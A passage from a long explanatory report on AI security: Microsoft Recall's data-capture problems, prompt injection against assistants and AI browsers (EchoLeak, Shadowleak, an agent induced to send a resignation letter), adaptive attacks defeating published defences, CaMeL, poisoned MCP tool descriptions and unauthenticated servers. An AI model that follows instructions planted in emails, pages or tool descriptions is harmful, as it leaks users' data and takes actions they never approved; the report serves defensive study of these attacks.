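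The last change was a filter, on by default. Microsoft claims only that it "helps reduce" the storage of passwords, national ID numbers and card numbers. ITPro's *Third time lucky?* says that Recall was caught capturing credit card and social security numbers, but it names no tester or date, so the captures may have happened before the filter existed. We therefore have only Microsoft's claim that the filter helps. Researchers could test it by entering a few hundred fake card numbers in different applications and counting how many Recall saved.

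### App makers block Recall

Some software companies blocked Recall without waiting for better evidence. About a year after Microsoft announced Recall, Signal, which makes an encrypted messaging app, began blocking it by default on Windows 11. Signal acknowledged Microsoft's adjustments but argued that the new version still put anything shown in a private messaging app at risk. It accepted that the block would make its own app less convenient but said Microsoft had left it no other option. Tech Newsday's *Microsoft’s Recall feature raises new security concerns despite overhaul* reports that the browser maker Brave and the ad-blocking company AdGuard also block Recall.

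Microsoft responds to this kind of worry by saying that Recall is optional and that users can exclude any app they like. Those choices protect the computer's owner, but not the people who write to them. If Alice sends Bob a disappearing message and Bob has turned Recall on, his computer may keep a picture of it, and Alice can't control his settings. Beaumont found in April 2025 that Microsoft still gave apps no way to opt out of recording. Such an option would have let Signal protect both of them without a workaround.

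### Which pressure worked

The timing and content of Microsoft's first changes are consistent with a response to the researchers' findings. Microsoft made Recall opt-in eight days after Beaumont posted that he had automated theft of the database. The same day, it announced that it would encrypt the search database and decrypt pictures only after a sign-in check, which addressed the problem he had shown.

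Publicity probably mattered too. Beaumont withheld technical details to give Microsoft time to act, but the company initially declined The Record's requests for comment that week. According to SecurityWeek, the reversal came when the criticism spread to the mainstream media.

Critics could also hold Microsoft to its recent security commitments. On 3 May it had declared security its top priority, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff to "do security" whenever it conflicted with another goal. Microsoft announced Recall 17 days later, so the commitment evidently didn't prevent the first design. But Beaumont wrote that Recall would show whether Nadella meant what he said, and Senator Ron Wyden complained that Microsoft was adding spyware to Windows less than a month after its pledge. Microsoft cited the commitment when it withdrew Recall, though it had an incentive to credit its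 own principles rather than its critics.

The evidence that government pressure caused the delay is weaker. Microsoft withdrew Recall on 13 June, the day its president was due to testify before a House of Representatives committee. The timing suggests a connection, but no regulator appears to have ordered the withdrawal.

Business customers seem to have influenced the terms of Recall's release more than its delay. BetaNews' *One of the most secure experiences we have ever built* reports that Microsoft, citing feedback from organisations, said at a November 2024 conference that Recall would be off by default for them. On 14 April 2025 the University of Pennsylvania's security office strongly urged its administrators to disable Recall, but Microsoft still released it that month.

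Most plausibly, the researchers supplied the evidence, and the press and the recent pledge made it too embarrassing to ignore. It's less clear what changed between 7 June, when Microsoft still meant to launch, and 13 June, when it dropped that plan. Microsoft may have been responding to the continuing criticism or the hearing, or its engineers may have realised that they couldn't rebuild Recall's security in eleven days.

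### Why a delay was possible

Microsoft could withdraw Recall with a single decision because it alone controlled the product and no customers depended on it yet. The new computers could go on sale without it, although Windows Central's *Microsoft postpones Windows Recall after major backlash* (2024) noted that they would be missing their headline AI feature.

Critics had a fixed launch date to work toward, and the flaw was easy to show before then. Beaumont had working software weeks before the launch, and people didn't need to understand encryption to see why a plain-text record of everything on their screen was dangerous. The research therefore came before public use. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the company's office assistant, was already on sale when researchers reported flaws in it.

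Microsoft didn't withdraw Recall after Hagenah's second finding in 2026. People were already using it by then, which makes withdrawal harder. The flaw was also narrower than the first, and Microsoft disputed that it was a flaw. GeekWire reported in April 2026 that fewer than 10% of Windows 11 computers could run Recall, which limited the number of people exposed.

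## Prompt injection: a known flaw in products already on sale

Recall's flaw became public a few weeks before Microsoft planned to launch the feature. Prompt injection became public in 2022, before companies connected chatbots to people's email, files and web browsers on a large scale. Companies sold the connected chatbots even though nobody had a complete defence against prompt injection.

### Why models confuse data with instructions

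Suppose Alice asks an AI assistant to summarise her unread emails. One, from a stranger, includes a sentence asking any AI that reads it to add a picnic to the calendar. The assistant receives Alice's request and the stranger's email as a single stream of text. If it treats the stranger's sentence as an instruction, it adds the picnic. A real attacker would ask for something more useful, such as a copy of her bank statements. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker writes something the assistant will later read, rather than talking to it directly.

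David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains the cause in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the NCSC published in December 2025. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far, and nothing inside it marks some of that text as instructions and the rest as data. Developers can label the stranger's email as data or train the model to prioritise Alice's request. Both make an attack harder, but the label is just more text, and the training only changes what the model is likely to do.

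SQL injection looks similar but has a proper fix. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. If a website pastes whatever a visitor types into an SQL command, a malicious visitor can type something that the database runs as part of the command. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's text so that the database never runs that text. Language models have no equivalent, so David C thinks it very possible that developers will never be able to stop prompt injection as completely as they can stop SQL injection.

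He also points out that SQL injection did enormous damage even though it was fixable. Researchers described it in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on databases and few had protected them. With prompt injection, by contrast, even a careful company has no complete defence.

### The flaw was public before the products were popular

The programmer Simon Willison wrote about the flaw in September 2022 and called it prompt injection. In 2023 Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the indirect form, in which hidden text on a web page made a chatbot override its rules. The dates below for Microsoft 365 Copilot come from *Trust No AI* (2024) and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025). The launch date of OpenAI's browser, Atlas, comes from Fortune (2025).

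| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2022 | Willison's post on prompt injection |
| 2023 | Greshake and colleagues demonstrate the indirect form |
| February 2024 | Microsoft 365 Copilot turns out to have a flaw that an attacker can exploit by email |
| Mid-2024 | More than 10,000 businesses have connected Copilot to their Microsoft 365 software |
| July 2024 | Microsoft fixes the February flaw |
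| January 2025 | Aim Security finds EchoLeak in Copilot and reports it to Microsoft |
| May 2025 | Microsoft fixes EchoLeak |
| June 2025 | Microsoft and Aim Security publish details of EchoLeak |
| October 2025 | OpenAI launches Atlas |

Research on the flaw was therefore ahead of use, but Copilot's customers lacked a defence. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* that deployment of generative AI in general "repeatedly" outpaces defensive responses. They chose representative cases instead of surveying the field systematically, so their review can't show how often this happens, but prompt injection fits the pattern well.

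### EchoLeak

Copilot can search an employee's emails and files to answer questions. To exploit EchoLeak, an attacker only had to send the employee an email that looked like ordinary business. When the employee later asked Copilot about something confidential, Copilot could pick up the attacker's email along with the company's documents and follow the instructions in that email. The instructions made Copilot put the confidential information in the web address of an image and include the image in its answer. The employee's software loaded the image automatically, which sent the information to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

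Microsoft had expected attacks of this kind and had built several defences. Each would have stopped a simpler attack, but Aim Security got past all of them. One program scanned for injected instructions, but it missed an email phrased as a request to a human. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed one way of writing them. Microsoft also blocked images from unapproved websites, but one of its own approved services could be made to fetch them.

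According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft knew of no attack on its customers, but an attack could have gone unnoticed because the victim would have seen at most a broken image. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its type, where "real-world" refers to a product on sale, not to actual victims.

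The fix took about four months. Microsoft installed it on its own servers, so it protected every customer at once. But it closed only one route of attack. The flaw from February 2024 also began with an email that made Copilot search the user's inbox, although the user then had to click a link. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July, and six months later Aim Security found a way to do the same thing without the click.

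ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, which can read a user's Gmail and browse the web, had a similar flaw, known as Shadowleak. In June 2025, researchers reported that an email with hidden text could make the feature send private messages to an attacker's website. The messages were sent from OpenAI's servers, so an employer monitoring its own computers might not have seen the leak. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August.

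A more thorough remedy is to stop the assistant from reading messages from outsiders. Reddy and Gujral say that Microsoft reportedly added options to restrict Copilot in this way. This should work against emailed attacks, but the assistant then can't summarise those messages, which is a large part of what many people use it for.

### AI browsers

An AI browser includes an agent that can click and type on websites, including those where the user is logged in. Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's Atlas are the best-known examples. Fortune reports that soon after Atlas launched, several researchers showed that a few words hidden in a Google Doc or a clipboard link could manipulate its agent. Brave, which had earlier disclosed a flaw in Comet, warned that all AI browsers are open to such attacks. Brave has an interest in saying this because it makes a rival browser, but OpenAI soon said much the same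 about Atlas.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) concedes that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to online scams. OpenAI has little reason to exaggerate the weaknesses of a browser agent it sells, though the comparison to scams may help it by lowering expectations. The NCSC, which sells no AI products, takes a similar view of prompt injection.

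In the same post, OpenAI describes an attack it discovered. An email planted in a user's inbox contained instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and resigned on the user's behalf.

OpenAI discovered this with an automated attacker, a model it trained to look for prompt injections. The attacker proposes text, tests it in a simulation of how the browser agent would respond, and revises it until the attack works. It can also read the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders can't, so it may find flaws before they do. OpenAI then trains the agent to resist the successful attacks, and it gave every Atlas user a version trained this way.

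OpenAI's post doesn't give the share of attacks that succeeded before or after the training, so the improvement is only assumed, though the method sounds promising.

### Twelve defences, attacked properly

Researchers have proposed many defences against prompt injection, and most did well in their creators' own tests. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve defences with methods adapted to each one. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the twelve, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

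| Defence | How it is meant to work | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds wording chosen to block harmful requests | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Every case tested |
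| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | A separate program flags suspicious text | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | A separate program flags suspicious text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether outside text distracts a model from a secret task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

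RPO and Circuit Breakers are defences against jailbreaks, and the other ten are against prompt injection. The results differ sharply from earlier ones. MetaSecAlign's creators had reported that attackers succeeded 2% of the time. When Nasr and colleagues ran the standard attacks, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as little as 1% of them.

The automated attacks work much like OpenAI's attacker. A program proposes some text, scores the system's response, keeps the most promising attempts and rewrites them. Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with $20,000 in prizes. More than 500 people took part, and between them they beat every challenge. On a subset of the challenges, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 100% for the contestants as a group.

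Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind when they did the research. Their employers might have preferred a different result, particularly Google, which makes Model Armor.

The tests were designed to find out whether the defences hold against a capable attacker, and they showed that the defences fail. The results are a less reliable guide to how often attacks would succeed in practice, because the attackers had plenty of computing power and could see how suspicious each attempt had looked to the programs that flag suspicious text. A criminal emailing a stranger's assistant usually gets no such feedback. Nasr and colleagues also say that these programs are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

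In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) used a weaker attacker that knew nothing about the defence and could see only whether each attempt succeeded. PIGuard, which had stopped every standard attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, let through 28% of theirs. This is well below the 71% that Nasr and colleagues achieved, although the two teams used different set-ups. A defence can apparently hinder an ill-informed attacker and still be much weaker than its original test suggested.

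### Why fixed tests mislead

Fixed tests often reuse known attacks from a public benchmark. A developer can train a defence on similar examples, and the defence may learn to recognise their wording rather than any feature common to all attacks. An attacker can rephrase a request in endless ways, so David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases.

The test also measures a defence's average success over a list of attacks, but an attacker needs only one to work. Even if a defence did stop 99% of attacks, someone who sent 100 emails would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one through, assuming each had an independent 1% chance. In practice, an attacker might do better by learning from the failures, or worse if the defence blocks all the emails for the same reason.

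A fixed list also can't include a type of attack that nobody has thought of yet. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that give the agent false information instead of instructions, such as a forged name for the author of a comment. The agent still does what the user asked, but it relies on the attacker's data. Against leading defences, ordinary injected instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, while the new attacks succeeded up to 50%. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the flaws the researchers reported in their products.

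### Limiting what the agent can do

The best case for progress comes from designs that assume a model will sometimes be fooled and limit what it can do when that happens. David C recommends a simple version, in which a model reading someone's text has no more power than that person. If a stranger can't send emails from Alice's account, an assistant reading the stranger's message shouldn't be able to either.

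CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is a more elaborate version. Suppose Alice asks her assistant to find her meeting notes and send a summary to Bob. CaMeL divides the work between two models:

1. A planning model sees Alice's request but not the notes, and writes a short program that finds the notes, has them summarised and sends the result to Bob.
2. A quarantined model reads the notes and writes the summary, but can't use any tools.
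3. An interpreter runs the program, keeps track of where each piece of data came from, and can refuse to send private data to someone who shouldn't have it.

If an attacker hides instructions in the notes, the quarantined model might write a misleading summary. But the program has no step that sends the notes to the attacker, and the quarantined model can't add one. This protection comes from the system's structure, much as it does with parameterised queries in SQL, and doesn't depend on recognising the attack.

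Researchers often test such defences on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security tests. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of the tasks.

In the more recent *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) adapted AgentDojo for systems where one agent assigns work to several others. They ran 949 attacks on each model, with and without CaMeL.

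| Model | Ordinary tasks completed, no CaMeL | Attacks that succeed, no CaMeL | Attacks that succeed, CaMeL on each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The few attacks that got past CaMeL all exploited the handover between agents. CaMeL's guarantee held for a single agent but did not extend to a system of several protected agents. One agent would correctly treat a web page as untrusted data but then include text from it in a request to another agent. The second agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model treated the attacker's words as instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues closed this gap by making agents pass untrusted data separately from their requests, after which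 no attack succeeded.

CaMeL also makes agents less useful. On another benchmark, AssetOpsBench, putting CaMeL on each agent reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Separating data from requests reduced it by a further 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the strongest two. If this trend continues, security measures will make agents less useful by a smaller margin as models improve. For now, a company that adopts CaMeL would probably notice its agents completing fewer tasks.

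Some of the drawbacks may be hard to remove, because the planning model has to decide what to do before the data is read. This works for "send the notes to Bob" but not for "do whatever this email asks". Ma and colleagues found that agents are most vulnerable when the user leaves the action open, and that people typically leave some details to the agent. OpenAI advises Atlas users not to tell the agent to review their emails and take whatever action is needed, but people want agents largely so that they don't have to spell out every step.

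The evidence for CaMeL also has gaps. Peters-Gill and colleagues used AgentDojo's standard attacks, and one of these researchers, Ilia Shumailov, helped design CaMeL. Nasr and colleagues didn't include CaMeL among their twelve defences, and five of those researchers also helped design it. The argument from CaMeL's design is stronger than these test results, but only an adaptive attack by outsiders would show whether the software implements that design correctly.

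The best independent evidence for this general approach concerns a different system, Progent, which restricts the tools an agent may use. Ma and colleagues found five defences that kept the success rate of standard attacks near zero on GPT-4o-mini, but only Progent remained effective when they switched to adaptive attacks.

### Are more capable models safer?

The results of Peters-Gill and colleagues without CaMeL suggest that more capable models are not always more vulnerable to prompt injection, even though they are better at following instructions, which might include an attacker's. The weakest model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, rarely carried out an attack, but it also failed most ordinary tasks, so it may have been unable to do what the attacker wanted. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were capable enough to carry out attacks. The newest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, were also capable but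 were hard to fool.

Five models are too few to establish a trend, and the type of test matters. BIPIA, an older benchmark, scores models on prepared inputs without making them complete a whole task with tools, so a weak model is presumably less likely to look safe on it just because it is incompetent.

The low rates for the newest models are encouraging because people outside OpenAI and Anthropic measured them. But they come from fixed attacks, as did MetaSecAlign's 2% rate, which rose to 96%. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading GPT-5.5's score as general immunity and cite a large adaptive red-teaming exercise in which attackers had some success against every frontier model tested. The newest models are probably harder to attack, but these results don't show by how much.

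### Did anyone slow down?

In late 2025, the analyst firm Gartner advised that heads of security "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future", as quoted in TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers — for Now*. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use*, Gartner was worried about prompt injection, but also that agents would give away passwords on fake websites or make expensive mistakes when buying things for the company, and that employees would have the browser complete their security training for them.

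Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* (2025) calls a blanket ban futile because the technology has already spread throughout businesses. That may well be true of AI in general, but the argument is less convincing for browsers, since many companies can control which programs their staff install. A ban would also reduce the harm even if some employees ignored it.

Gartner wanted companies to block AI browsers until they can manage the risks adequately. If OpenAI and the NCSC are right that prompt injection may never go away, each company would have to decide how much risk it can accept rather than wait for a fix. David C says a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

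OpenAI kept Atlas available while it worked on the problem. In its December post, it describes a security update and mentions no pause or withdrawal. It advises users to stay logged out of websites when the agent doesn't need their accounts, and to check carefully before approving a purchase or an email. OpenAI says it was building defences long before the launch, so it may have delayed Atlas then, though the post doesn't say so.

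Microsoft could redesign Recall and then release it, but a browser maker that waited for a complete defence against prompt injection might never launch. That gives it a strong reason to release the product and improve the defences later, leaving users with much of the risk in the meantime.

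## The Model Context Protocol: a standard that spread before its security

Microsoft controls Copilot's connections to email and files, so it could fix EchoLeak on its own servers. Many AI agents instead connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that thousands of developers have built on. No single company can fix or withdraw what they have built.

Anthropic released MCP on 25 November 2024. According to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024), every new data source had previously needed its own connector. As Zhang and colleagues explain, a shared standard requires one connector for each assistant and one for each service, instead of one for every pairing. Linking five assistants to 20 services might have taken 100 connectors before MCP, but takes 25 with it.

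### What one request takes on trust

Suppose Alice asks her assistant to add up her expenses and email the total to Bob. The assistant uses two MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools. One offers a calculator and the other sends email.

1. **The assistant asks each server what tools it has.** Each tool comes with a description in ordinary language, which the assistant passes to the model. Alice has to trust that the description is honest and hasn't changed since she approved the tool.
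2. **The model picks a tool and fills in the inputs.** It reads every server's descriptions together, so Alice has to trust that the calculator's description won't affect how the model sends email.
3. **The assistant may ask Alice to approve.** She has to trust that the screen shows everything the assistant is about to send.
4. **The request goes to the server.** Alice has to trust that the server checks who is asking, or a stranger could use her email tool too.
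5. **The server runs the tool.** She has to trust that it handles the inputs safely and doesn't, for example, run them as commands.
6. **The result goes back to the model.** She has to trust that it contains no hidden instructions, which the model might follow because it can't reliably tell them from data.

On 1 April 2025, Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) showed that trust in the first three steps could be misplaced. Invariant Labs wrote a tool that adds two numbers, and put instructions in its description for the model to read the user's private login keys and send them as an extra input. Cursor, a popular coding assistant, followed these instructions. It asked the user for approval first, but the approval window didn't show the full input, so the user couldn't see the keys.

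In a second experiment, the researchers connected Cursor to this kind of malicious calculator and to a trustworthy email tool. The calculator's description contained an instruction to send all email to the attacker. Cursor followed it even when the user had named a different recipient, and the attack didn't require the user to run the calculator.

Invariant Labs recommended showing users the full tool descriptions, isolating servers from one another, and pinning the descriptions. With pinning, the assistant stores a checksum of each description and stops if the description changes. The company sells security tools for agents, so it had a commercial interest in the problem, but anyone could repeat its experiments.

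Pinning could lead Alice to approve changes without reading them. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of servers in an MCP registry, found that 41% had published more than one version. Most updates are presumably harmless, so if an assistant asked Alice about every change, she might get used to clicking "approve".

### Optional authorisation

MCP had no authentication at launch. This was defensible at first because Anthropic began with local servers, which run on the user's own computer and which strangers on the internet can't normally reach. Anthropic promised to release tools for remote servers later. The omission became serious when developers put servers online.

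The revision of 26 March 2025 added a new authorisation framework, according to the project's list of changes (Model Context Protocol, 2025). It uses OAuth, a widely used system for letting a program access someone's account without receiving the password. In the current version (Model Context Protocol, *Authorization*, 2026), the email server rejects the assistant's first request and sends it the address where Alice can sign in. Once she has signed in through her browser and approved the access, the sign-in service gives the assistant a token, which it attaches to every later request. The email server must check that the service issued the token for that particular server, so that a token for the calculator can't give access to her email.

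OAuth protects the fourth step above but does little to protect the others. A malicious server can have a perfect login system and still provide false tool descriptions. Invariant Labs published this attack six days after the revision.

Authorisation is also optional, both in the March 2025 version of the protocol (Model Context Protocol, 2025) and in the July 2026 version. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead describes OAuth as mandatory from March 2025. A server that only gives out weather forecasts doesn't need a login, so there is a case for making authorisation optional, but this leaves the decision to whoever sets up the server.

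Most of the later dates below come from Zhang and colleagues. OWASP is a non-profit that publishes lists of the most serious software security risks, and NIST is the US standards agency.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2022 | Willison names prompt injection |
| 25 November 2024 | Anthropic releases MCP without authentication |
| 26 March 2025 | MCP gains optional authorisation |
| 1 April 2025 | Invariant Labs describes poisoned tool descriptions |
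| December 2025 | OWASP publishes a top ten of risks for AI agents |
| January 2026 | Singapore publishes a governance framework for agents |
| February 2026 | NIST starts an initiative on agent standards |
| 28 July 2026 | MCP's fifth version appears, with authorisation still optional |

Researchers therefore knew about the general flaw two years before MCP existed, but nobody published a study of it in tool descriptions until four months after the release. By then other large developers had adopted MCP, and Invariant Labs listed OpenAI among the providers affected. In August 2025 a benchmark called MCPTox still found that poisoned descriptions worked 72.8% of the time on OpenAI's o1-mini, though o1-mini is now an old model and the result is weak evidence about current ones.

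### How many servers lack a login

There were more than 10,000 public MCP servers by December 2025, according to Zhang and colleagues. The census in *Same Name, Different Server* found 17,190 servers in the registry that declared a code repository, or 79.4% of the total, which implies about 21,650 servers by August 2026. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that monthly downloads of the software for building with MCP grew from 97 million to more than 400 million over roughly the same period. Downloads exaggerate the number of users, because automated systems may download the same package many times. Many servers also attract little interest. In the census, 7,156 had no stars, which developers use to bookmark code they like.

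Zhou and colleagues found 7,973 live servers on the internet and checked how each one controlled access. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) scanned fewer servers in July 2026 and ran limited attacks on some of them to look for flaws.

| | Zhou and colleagues | Padilla |
|---|---|---|
| Needs no credential at all | 40.6% of 7,973 | 22.8% of 464 |
| Doesn't use OAuth | 69.6% of 7,973 | 91.8% of 414 |

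Padilla gives more prominence to the 91.8%, but many of those servers require a password-like key instead of OAuth, so the figure is not the share of servers that anyone can use. Padilla's figure for servers with no protection is 22.8%, which is lower than that of Zhou and colleagues. The two scans looked for servers in different places, so the difference doesn't show that security improved. Padilla also left out servers that answered with an authentication error, so the true share without protection was probably below 22.8%.

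Many of the open servers may have little worth stealing. Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection and found that most were tests or demonstrations. But one, a company's internal server put online without a login, gave anyone access to more than 5,000 customer records with names, phone numbers and addresses. Padilla found that 193 of 464 servers had disappeared three days later and blames hurried deployment without security review, though short-lived demonstrations would produce the same pattern.

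Servers that require a login can also be insecure. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one, some serious enough to let an attacker take over accounts. The sample probably makes OAuth servers look worse than they are, since the researchers couldn't test 316 servers behind strict corporate access controls. Even so, the use of OAuth is poor evidence that a server is secure.

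The most common flaws involved dynamic client registration and appeared on 96.6% of the servers tested. This feature lets an assistant register with a sign-in service automatically. It helped MCP spread, because a server's owner can't know in advance every assistant that people will use, but it also lets an attacker's program register. Model Context Protocol (2026), the announcement of the July version, deprecates the feature in favour of a safer method. The old feature will keep working until a later version removes it, and the project now gives at least twelve months' notice of removals.

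Some of the flaws are much older than AI agents. Padilla confirmed a case of SQL injection. More research wouldn't have prevented it, because the server's developer only needed to apply the existing fix.

### Was 14 months slow?

Zhang and colleagues compare the 14 months between MCP's release and Singapore's framework with the delays for three earlier technologies. Guidance has been arriving faster by their figures, but they argue that the shorter delay may do more harm because AI's abilities grow so quickly.

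| Technology | Start | End | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Databases behind websites | SQL injection documented, 1998 | OWASP Top 10, 2004 | 6 years |
| Mobile apps | iPhone released, 2007 | OWASP Mobile Top 10, 2014 | 7 years |
| Connected devices | Mirai attacks, 2016 | Governance framework, 2020 | 4 years |
| AI agents | MCP released, November 2024 | Singapore's framework, January 2026 | 14 months |

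The first interval should be five years, because OWASP published its first Top 10 in 2003 and the 2004 list was an update. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the endpoints differ, but using an OWASP list as the endpoint throughout makes little difference. The interval for AI agents falls to 13 months, and those for databases and mobile apps stay the same. Connected devices drop out because their interval ends with a different kind of document.

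The starting points matter more. Two of the intervals start with a product, one with the discovery of a flaw, and one with Mirai, malicious software that had already hijacked large numbers of devices. If we start from the first public description of the flaw, as the SQL injection figure does, the OWASP list for agents came three years and three months after prompt injection got its name in September 2022. That is faster than the five years for SQL injection by a factor of about one and a half, compared with a factor of five in the original comparison. If we start instead from the first study of poisoned tool descriptions, the interval is only eight months. OWASP's separate list for language-model applications has ranked prompt injection first in two successive editions, and counting that list as the first guidance would change the result again.

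Guidance alone also doesn't prevent attacks. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, years after OWASP published its first list of web security risks. The lists for AI agents are recent, and the scans of MCP servers suggest that many developers haven't yet followed much older advice about logins and database commands.

A short delay can also expose more people than a long one. If a million people use an unprotected product for 14 months, their total exposure equals that of about 167,000 people over seven years. Nobody has comparable user counts for all four technologies, so we can't tell which delay led to the most exposure. Comparing the lengths of the delays still undermines the claim that institutions are reacting more slowly than they used to, but it doesn't show whether they are reacting fast enough for a technology that spreads this quickly.

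### Shared components

Developers who connect agents to outside tools usually rely on software that other people wrote, and one flaw in it can affect all its users. Zhang and colleagues cite a flaw in mcp-remote, a connector program with more than 437,000 downloads, that let attackers run their own code on a victim's computer. The flaw's severity score was 9.6 out of 10.

An attacker can also plant a flaw. *Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026) describes a March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, an open-source program that passes requests between applications and AI models. Attackers added malicious code to two versions on PyPI, the main public library of Python software, and stole login details from thousands of organisations before anyone noticed.

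Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi also report that about 36% of cloud environments contain LiteLLM. Their account is second-hand and only a paragraph long, so both numbers need confirmation. Even if correct, the 36% would overstate the damage, because only organisations that installed one of the two bad versions ran the malicious code. A company that had pinned an older version should have escaped. The others would have needed to change their passwords as well as remove the bad versions, since thieves can keep using stolen passwords until the owners change them.

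### Why an open standard is hard to pause

No one can withdraw MCP with a single decision, as Microsoft could with Recall after researchers criticized it. A foundation under the Linux Foundation now maintains the MCP specification but doesn't run the servers, so existing servers and assistants would keep working even if the foundation withdrew the specification.

The maintainers can improve new versions, but they must avoid breaking products that depend on the old ones. AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft endorsed the July release and offer services built on MCP. The twelve months' notice protects such companies and their customers from sudden changes, but it keeps known weaknesses in use longer.

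The makers of assistants have more control. Anthropic lists over 950 servers in Claude's directory, a small fraction of those in the registry, and could remove one that turned out to be malicious. Makers could also block their assistants from connecting to remote servers that don't require a login, or to servers whose tool descriptions have changed. A company that did this alone might lose customers to a rival whose assistant worked with more tools, so each has a reason to wait for the others.

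Employers can act without waiting for the industry. Willison warns against giving an agent private data, exposure to untrusted instructions and a way to send information out at the same time, which MCP makes easy to do by accident. A company can, for example, let its agent read customer records but block it from browsing the web or emailing outsiders. Anthropic is testing a way for Claude to reach servers inside a private network without putting them on the internet, which could have prevented the leak of customer records that Zhou and colleagues found.

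The public specification has also helped researchers. It let both Padilla and Zhou's team write programs that recognised MCP servers and tested them without the developers' cooperation. Within two years of MCP's release, outsiders had measured how thousands of servers handle logins.

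## AI-written code: rapid use and measured security

Padilla's scan of MCP servers showed that old mistakes such as SQL injection still appear in new software. AI now generates a large share of the new code at some of the largest software companies, so its coding patterns, good or bad, spread to many products.

### How much code AI writes

According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, AI generated 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% by April 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Both companies sell AI coding tools and calculated these figures themselves.

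Google's and Anthropic's figures also measure different things. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* that Google's figure covers new code that AI generated and engineers approved. Anthropic's figure is the share of lines merged into its production code that it can trace to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

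Outside these companies the share is probably lower. A study in *Science*, described by Fortune (2026), estimated that AI wrote about 29% of Python functions from the US on GitHub, the main site for storing and sharing code, and a smaller share of those from elsewhere. The total amount of code is growing too. Anthropic says GitHub received about a billion commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025 and was receiving 275 million a week by mid-2026, though a commit can be as small as one corrected typo.

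### The early studies

Researchers were testing the security of AI-written code well before it made up a quarter of Google's output. In 2021, Pearce and colleagues gave GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, programming scenarios chosen for their security risks. About 40% of the programs it generated were vulnerable. Another team had ChatGPT write 21 programs, and only five were secure without further prompting, as Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) recount in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*

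These results don't show how often ordinary AI-written code is vulnerable, because most code doesn't involve such risky operations. They also don't show whether a human would have done better. Perry and colleagues studied that question in 2022 and found that participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident that it was secure. But the assistant they used is now several generations old.

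### The same tasks on newer models

To find out whether models are improving, researchers have to give successive versions the same tasks. Santos de Moura and colleagues gave 119 tasks to 32 models from seven developers. Each task asks for a short function and doesn't mention security. One set of tests checks whether the function works, and another runs it on an input designed to exploit the security flaw that the task makes likely. Each model answered each task 100 times, producing 380,800 programs in total.

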